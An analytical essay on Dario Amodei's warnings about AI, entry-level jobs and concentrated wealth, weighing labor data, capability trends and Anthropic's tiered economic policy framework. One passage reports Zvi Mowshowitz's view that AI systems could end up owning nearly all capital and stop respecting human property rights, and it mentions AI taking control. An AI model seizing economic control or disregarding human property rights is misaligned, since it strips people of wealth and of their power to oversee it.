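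Interest rates are the most popular alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and firms that pay more to borrow tend to hire less. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google made this objection to the Stanford study. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked. Their adjustment isn't perfect, because it relies on how occupations responded before 2020 and mostly captures the effect on industries that make goods.

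Remote work is harder to rule out, since AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. That would make sense if beginners learn more slowly without colleagues beside them. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and falling employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

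Young people also suffer more than others whenever hiring slows, because more of them need to be hired. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in summer jobs for teenagers in parts of the economy that AI barely touches. Slow hiring can explain why the job market is bad for young people in general, but not why their employment has grown in jobs less exposed to AI and shrunk in more exposed ones.

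### Why layoff announcements are poor evidence

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that employment in construction tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, though few people laid off from jobs such as copywriting will move into construction.

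Goldman's count could be too high or too low. Blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive look better than blaming falling sales, and economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) note that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs with other causes. But companies don't announce the graduates they didn't hire, and the payroll data suggest that most of the change has been in graduate hiring. The count is therefore only weak evidence for Amodei if it rises, or against him if it is low.

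### What AI can do and how much people use it

AI's abilities have grown far faster than its effects on employment. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. Still, the trend strongly supports Amodei's premise that AI is improving too quickly for people to retrain comfortably.

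Use at work is growing more slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. Genre and Parpais found for the Banque de France that two-thirds of firms in France with 20 or more employees reported using generative AI in early 2026. The French figure leaves out the smallest firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the Census Bureau's.

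These surveys don't measure how much work AI is doing. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and as Tawil points out, a yes or no answer reveals little about how they use it or how much. A law firm where one partner tidies up emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has stopped hiring junior lawyers. Massenkoff and McCrory's figures are more informative. In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. The figure for AI as a whole must be higher, since people also use other companies' models.

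Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly the use of AI will catch up with its abilities. The surveys so far can't settle this, but a few more years of survey data might.

Amodei's most radical premise, that AI will also take the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move into, has not been tested. A test would require many displaced workers and some years to see where they went, and so far few people have lost existing jobs to AI. It would be a warning sign if the employment gap spread to older workers. Among those aged 26–30, employment in the most exposed jobs has grown about five points less than in the least exposed, but that difference could still be due to chance.

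### Has Amodei changed his mind?

At an Anthropic event in May 2026 with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei returned to his example of a job that is 90% automated and made the hopeful case that the remaining work expands. Lichtenberg presented this as a new narrative, but the January essay contains the same example, followed by the argument that AI will take over the last 10% too. Amodei left out that second step at the event, though he did warn that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that "it's possible you get these weird behaviors and this big disruption".

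Amodei sounded gloomier a month later, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He sees "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and suggests that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote, he adds that the speed of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, the two mechanisms his critics rely on most.

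Amodei's position is essentially the one he took in January, but he emphasizes different parts of it and is somewhat more cautious. In January he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the old pattern, while in June he wrote only of "a decent possibility" of lasting losses. The June essay also leaves out the forecast about half of entry-level jobs and gives no dates for job losses.

Lichtenberg also argues that McCrory's findings undermine the size and timing of Amodei's forecast, because the unemployment data should already show some damage. But in January Amodei did not think the damage had begun, and McCrory's unemployment prediction only runs to July 2027. Both could be right if most of the losses came in 2028 or 2029.

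McCrory and Amodei disagree about what kind of technology AI is. McCrory thinks it makes skilled people more productive, and he points out that users who know their field get more out of Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. Amodei thinks AI will eventually replace those people. If Amodei is right, expert users' advantage should shrink as the models improve, and Anthropic can check that in its data each time it releases a new model.

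## Concentrated wealth and the remedies proposed

Amodei would worry about concentrated wealth even if nobody became poor. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies to support everyone, people would have a comfortable income but could no longer threaten to strike, because the economy would run just as well without them. He argues that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. A government that depends on people's work has a practical reason to listen to them. Amodei fears that the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working if AI removes that reason.

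He also fears that a few very rich people could come to control policy. That could happen even if everyone had a job, as most people did during America's Gilded Age in the late 19th century. Taxing billionaires may reduce their influence, but it doesn't restore the need for other people's work.

### The size of the fortunes

Amodei measures great fortunes against GDP. John D. Rockefeller's was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion in January 2026. Musk's wealth reached $1.32 trillion in June, after his rocket company SpaceX went public, fell to $683.6 billion by the start of August and recovered to $1.04 trillion in October, according to Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) put it above $900 billion on 3 December. That is about 3% of GDP, and even the August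 low was above Rockefeller's share.

But Musk is an outlier. Larry Page, the second-richest person in October, had about $297 billion, or 1% of GDP, half of Rockefeller's share. Amodei is right that the largest fortune has passed the old record, but one man's fortune is weak evidence about how the rest of the country's wealth is distributed.

Amodei also points out that wealth is a stock (what someone owns at one moment), while GDP is a flow (what a country produces in a year). US households own several times the country's annual GDP, so a fortune like Musk's, equal to 3% of GDP, is well under 1% of household wealth. The ratio of wealth to GDP is still a reasonable way to compare Musk with Rockefeller, although it also rises when share prices grow faster than the economy.

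A much smaller fortune can give its owner a strong reason to spend money on politics. Fortune magazine reported in October that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million to fight a proposed California billionaire tax that could cost him $13 billion. The spending is worthwhile for Brin if it makes the tax one percentage point less likely.

Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps firms that build products on AI earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue, being valued at about $30 trillion, and creating personal fortunes "well into the trillions". In a footnote, he values all labor at $60 trillion a year, which must be a worldwide figure because it is twice US GDP. If AI did all that work for 20% of what people cost, customers would pay $12 trillion a year, and a company with a quarter of the market would receive the $3 trillion.

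The calculation assumes that AI does everything people are now paid to do. If it did half of that work, the company would earn $1.5 trillion, though Amodei expects demand to grow as labor gets cheaper. He also doesn't make clear whether he means one company, as in the footnote, or several, as the main text suggests. A founder with 10% of a single $30 trillion company would have $3 trillion. If ten equal companies shared that value, a 10% stake in one would be worth $300 billion, less than half what Musk already had in January.

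The $30 trillion is ten times the revenue. Investors pay that multiple for companies they expect to grow quickly, but a company that already supplied a quarter of the world's labor would need overall demand to keep growing.

Amodei's assumption about price is in some tension with his fears about wages. Human wages would fall furthest if AI were very cheap, but AI companies would earn more from the same work if AI stayed fairly expensive. If competition pushed the price down from 20% of the human cost to 2%, the company in the footnote would earn only $300 billion, unless customers bought much more. Even at 20%, employers would save $48 trillion a year, four times what they paid for AI. Inequality would depend heavily on whether employers passed that saving on to consumers as lower prices or kept it for shareholders.

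### Would the owners of capital take everything?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extend the argument to full automation. They start from Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They argue that this process used to correct itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

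Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for holdings of public stock. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think income inequality could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality.

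The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labor's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions, if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital kept growing forever. Capital can keep growing only if each new machine earns investors enough, no matter how many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, the capital stock stops growing, and capital's share of income might level off at 70% or 80%.

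Albrecht's point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because newer chips do the same work for less, which also means that the same savings buy more computing power each year. He is right that Trammell and Patel need strong assumptions to conclude that labor's share of income falls to zero, but Amodei's argument doesn't require a fall that large. If the share fell from about 60% to 20%, most people would lose much of their economic leverage, and the owners of capital would have far more money to spend on politics.

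In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says both sides are asking the wrong question because they assume that people will still own the capital. If the law let AI systems own property, he argues, the AI systems that invested best would end up with nearly all of it, and rich humans would lose out along with everyone else. He also doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would keep respecting human property rights.

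In "Player piano", Amodei leaves out the danger of AI taking control. This makes the economic question easier to discuss, but the two are hard to separate. A billionaire who lets AI make all his investment decisions has given up much of his control over the money, even if AI never legally owns anything.

Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's claim about democracy but draws a bleaker conclusion, writing in his commentary on the essay that ordinary people's leverage "is going to go away" and that he doesn't see any distribution of wealth changing that. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needed their work, and that societies could deliberately preserve a milder version of that power. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. The proposal is odd, and they don't explain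 how it would work. Still, they are right that political power doesn't come only from work. Retired people have little economic leverage, but governments listen to them because they vote. However, those governments run countries that still need most adults to work, so the example may not apply to countries that don't.

### The January remedies

Amodei first asks for better data, because governments don't know in enough detail which firms use AI and what they use it for. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, broken down by industry, task and place.

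Amodei also wants AI companies to steer their customers from "cost savings" to "innovation". If AI makes a firm's accountants twice as productive, the firm can dismiss half of them or serve twice as many clients. Anthropic can encourage the second choice, but Amodei admits that the market will produce both and that an AI company must serve both kinds of customer to stay competitive.

Employers could also find new roles for their staff. Amodei suggests that in a much richer future, they might keep paying people who no longer contribute anything of economic value. These measures would help people who already have jobs but not graduates who can't get hired, and the evidence so far suggests that those graduates are the ones losing out.

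His fourth remedy is philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has committed to match. The pledge is unusually generous, though a founder with $100 billion would still have $20 billion left. It might not spread power much either, because donors choose the causes. US foundations generally have to spend only 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel point out that if investments earned far more than 5%, a foundation could meet this rule and keep growing. The pledge's effect therefore depends a lot on how quickly the founders' money is spent.

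Amodei thinks a problem this large will ultimately need government intervention, and he supports progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He counts "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the bad ideas, but he never says what rate a good tax would have.

Amodei wants companies to keep wealth out of politics by arguing for good policies without allying themselves with any administration. He notes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spent openly disagreeing with the government on AI regulation and export controls. This suggests that speaking out needn't ruin a company, but the same rise made Anthropic's owners much richer. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give its policy proposals "substantial financial backing". He may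 well be right about those policies, but a rich AI company would still be using its money to influence government.

### What June 2026 added

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments will probably need to support a significant share of workers in the long term. One possibility is a universal basic income, which pays everyone whether or not they work. Taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could fund it. He also wants AI companies to have more internal checks on their power, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

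The details are in the company's Economic Policy Framework, published alongside the essay. Anthropic (2026) proposes different measures for three levels of unemployment, which it calls tiers:

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% (Tier 1) | Universal capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers |
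| About 10% (Tier 2) | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks (Tier 3) | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a public fund that owns stakes in AI, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching |

The capital accounts would build on existing federal accounts that children receive at birth. Anthropic wants to extend them first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. It admits that they would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, because investments need time to grow. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $1,225 after three years and $3,870 after twenty.

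Anthropic would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies, but its framework doesn't specify who would pay for them. If the companies had to donate the shares, existing shareholders would bear the cost. If the government bought them, public money would push up the value of companies like Anthropic.

If someone lost a $60,000 job and took one at $40,000, wage insurance would pay part of the $20,000 difference for a limited time. Anthropic cites a US study in which wage insurance got more people back into work and covered its own cost through higher income tax revenue and lower unemployment payments. The company also acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The US result may not carry over to a severe AI shock, because wage insurance makes a lower-paid job more attractive but can't help if there are no jobs to take. It also wouldn't help graduates looking for their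 first job. They would have to wait for the basic-needs payments in Tier 2, which also cover new entrants who have searched for work without success.

The boldest proposal is for government regulations and incentives to slow the replacement of workers, which Anthropic would support if disruption reached Tier 2. The rules would have to apply to every firm because, as Anthropic notes, a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Slower change would let more of the adjustment happen through retirement, and it would probably reduce Anthropic's own sales. But the framework doesn't specify what the rules would require, and American firms would still lose business to foreign rivals unless other countries adopted similar rules.

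The triggers fit Amodei's own forecast badly. If one job in ten is an entry-level office job, his forecast implies that AI would eliminate 5% of all jobs. Unemployment would then rise from November's 4.0% to about 9% at most, which is still below Tier 2. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

Tier 3 is vaguer still, because the framework doesn't specify which peak in unemployment it means. The US rate reached about 25% in 1933 and almost 15% in April 2020. No tier depends on the concentration of wealth. Fortunes could reach the trillions while unemployment stayed at 5%, and nothing in the plan would address the danger to democracy that Amodei described in January.

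### Who would pay

Anthropic gives a good reason for looking at new taxes. The United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so if income shifted from wages to profits, the government would collect a smaller share of the economy just as more people needed help. The company's options include higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes and levies on AI use. A levy could be based on revenue, computing power or the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing" to pay its fair share, but it isn't yet ready to advocate any of these taxes and suggests no rates.

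The rates matter because a basic income is expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or more than a tenth of GDP. Even if the United States could tax all of the $3 trillion in revenue that Amodei imagines, a 10% levy would raise $300 billion, enough for about $90 a month per adult. A substantial basic income would need a much higher rate or a much broader tax.

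A levy on AI use would also fall equally on helpful and harmful uses. A clinic that used AI to see more patients would pay the same per token as a call center that used it to replace its staff. A tax on profits would avoid some of this problem, but Albrecht warns that workers may end up paying taxes on capital. If savers require a 5% return after tax and the government takes half the return, they will fund only machines that earn at least 10%. Firms then have less equipment, workers produce less and wages fall. He thinks the effect would be worse if machines could easily replace people, because firms would cut their investment more sharply.

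His warning applies best while most people still live on wages. It applies less to exceptional profits, because a founder who would have built the company for $10 billion will still build it if a tax cuts the reward from $100 billion to $50 billion. If wages have already collapsed, people need income from somewhere else. Mowshowitz argues that the economy would then be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, provided people could still collect it.

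A tax on capital could be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile, since robot factories need no local workforce. If investments earned 5% a year, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would take around a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100% a year, it would take one year. Countries would therefore have to agree on taxes, but each would also have more to gain by undercutting the others.

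The order of the framework's measures also raises a question about Anthropic's interests, since the company profits from the technology and is helping to design the response to it. The early measures would cost AI companies little, because taxpayers would fund the wage insurance and training grants, and the framework proposes new taxes on AI only after unemployment has broken records. In January, Amodei had argued that the level of inequality justified higher taxes even without mass unemployment. However, Anthropic wants governments to require AI companies to report how customers use their models and how that affects workers. It also says it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends. It has committed $350 million, which is a large sum for research but would fund the basic income above for less than an hour. Research on economic policies will get $200 million of this, and fellowships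 for people early in their careers will get $150 million.

Anthropic and Amodei say much less about countries without large AI companies. Anthropic explains that it started with the United States because it is based there and because Americans use Claude more than people in any other country. It notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, and urges governments to build better systems for delivering benefits. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their economic support and hopes cooperation will help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, but neither he nor Anthropic proposes sending those countries a share of the tax revenue.

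For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and make cheap labor more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that advantage. If an American AI system took over the work of a poor country's call centers, the workers would lose their wages, and most of the profits and much of the tax on them would go to the United States. The country could tax its own firms' use of AI, but that would make those firms less competitive.
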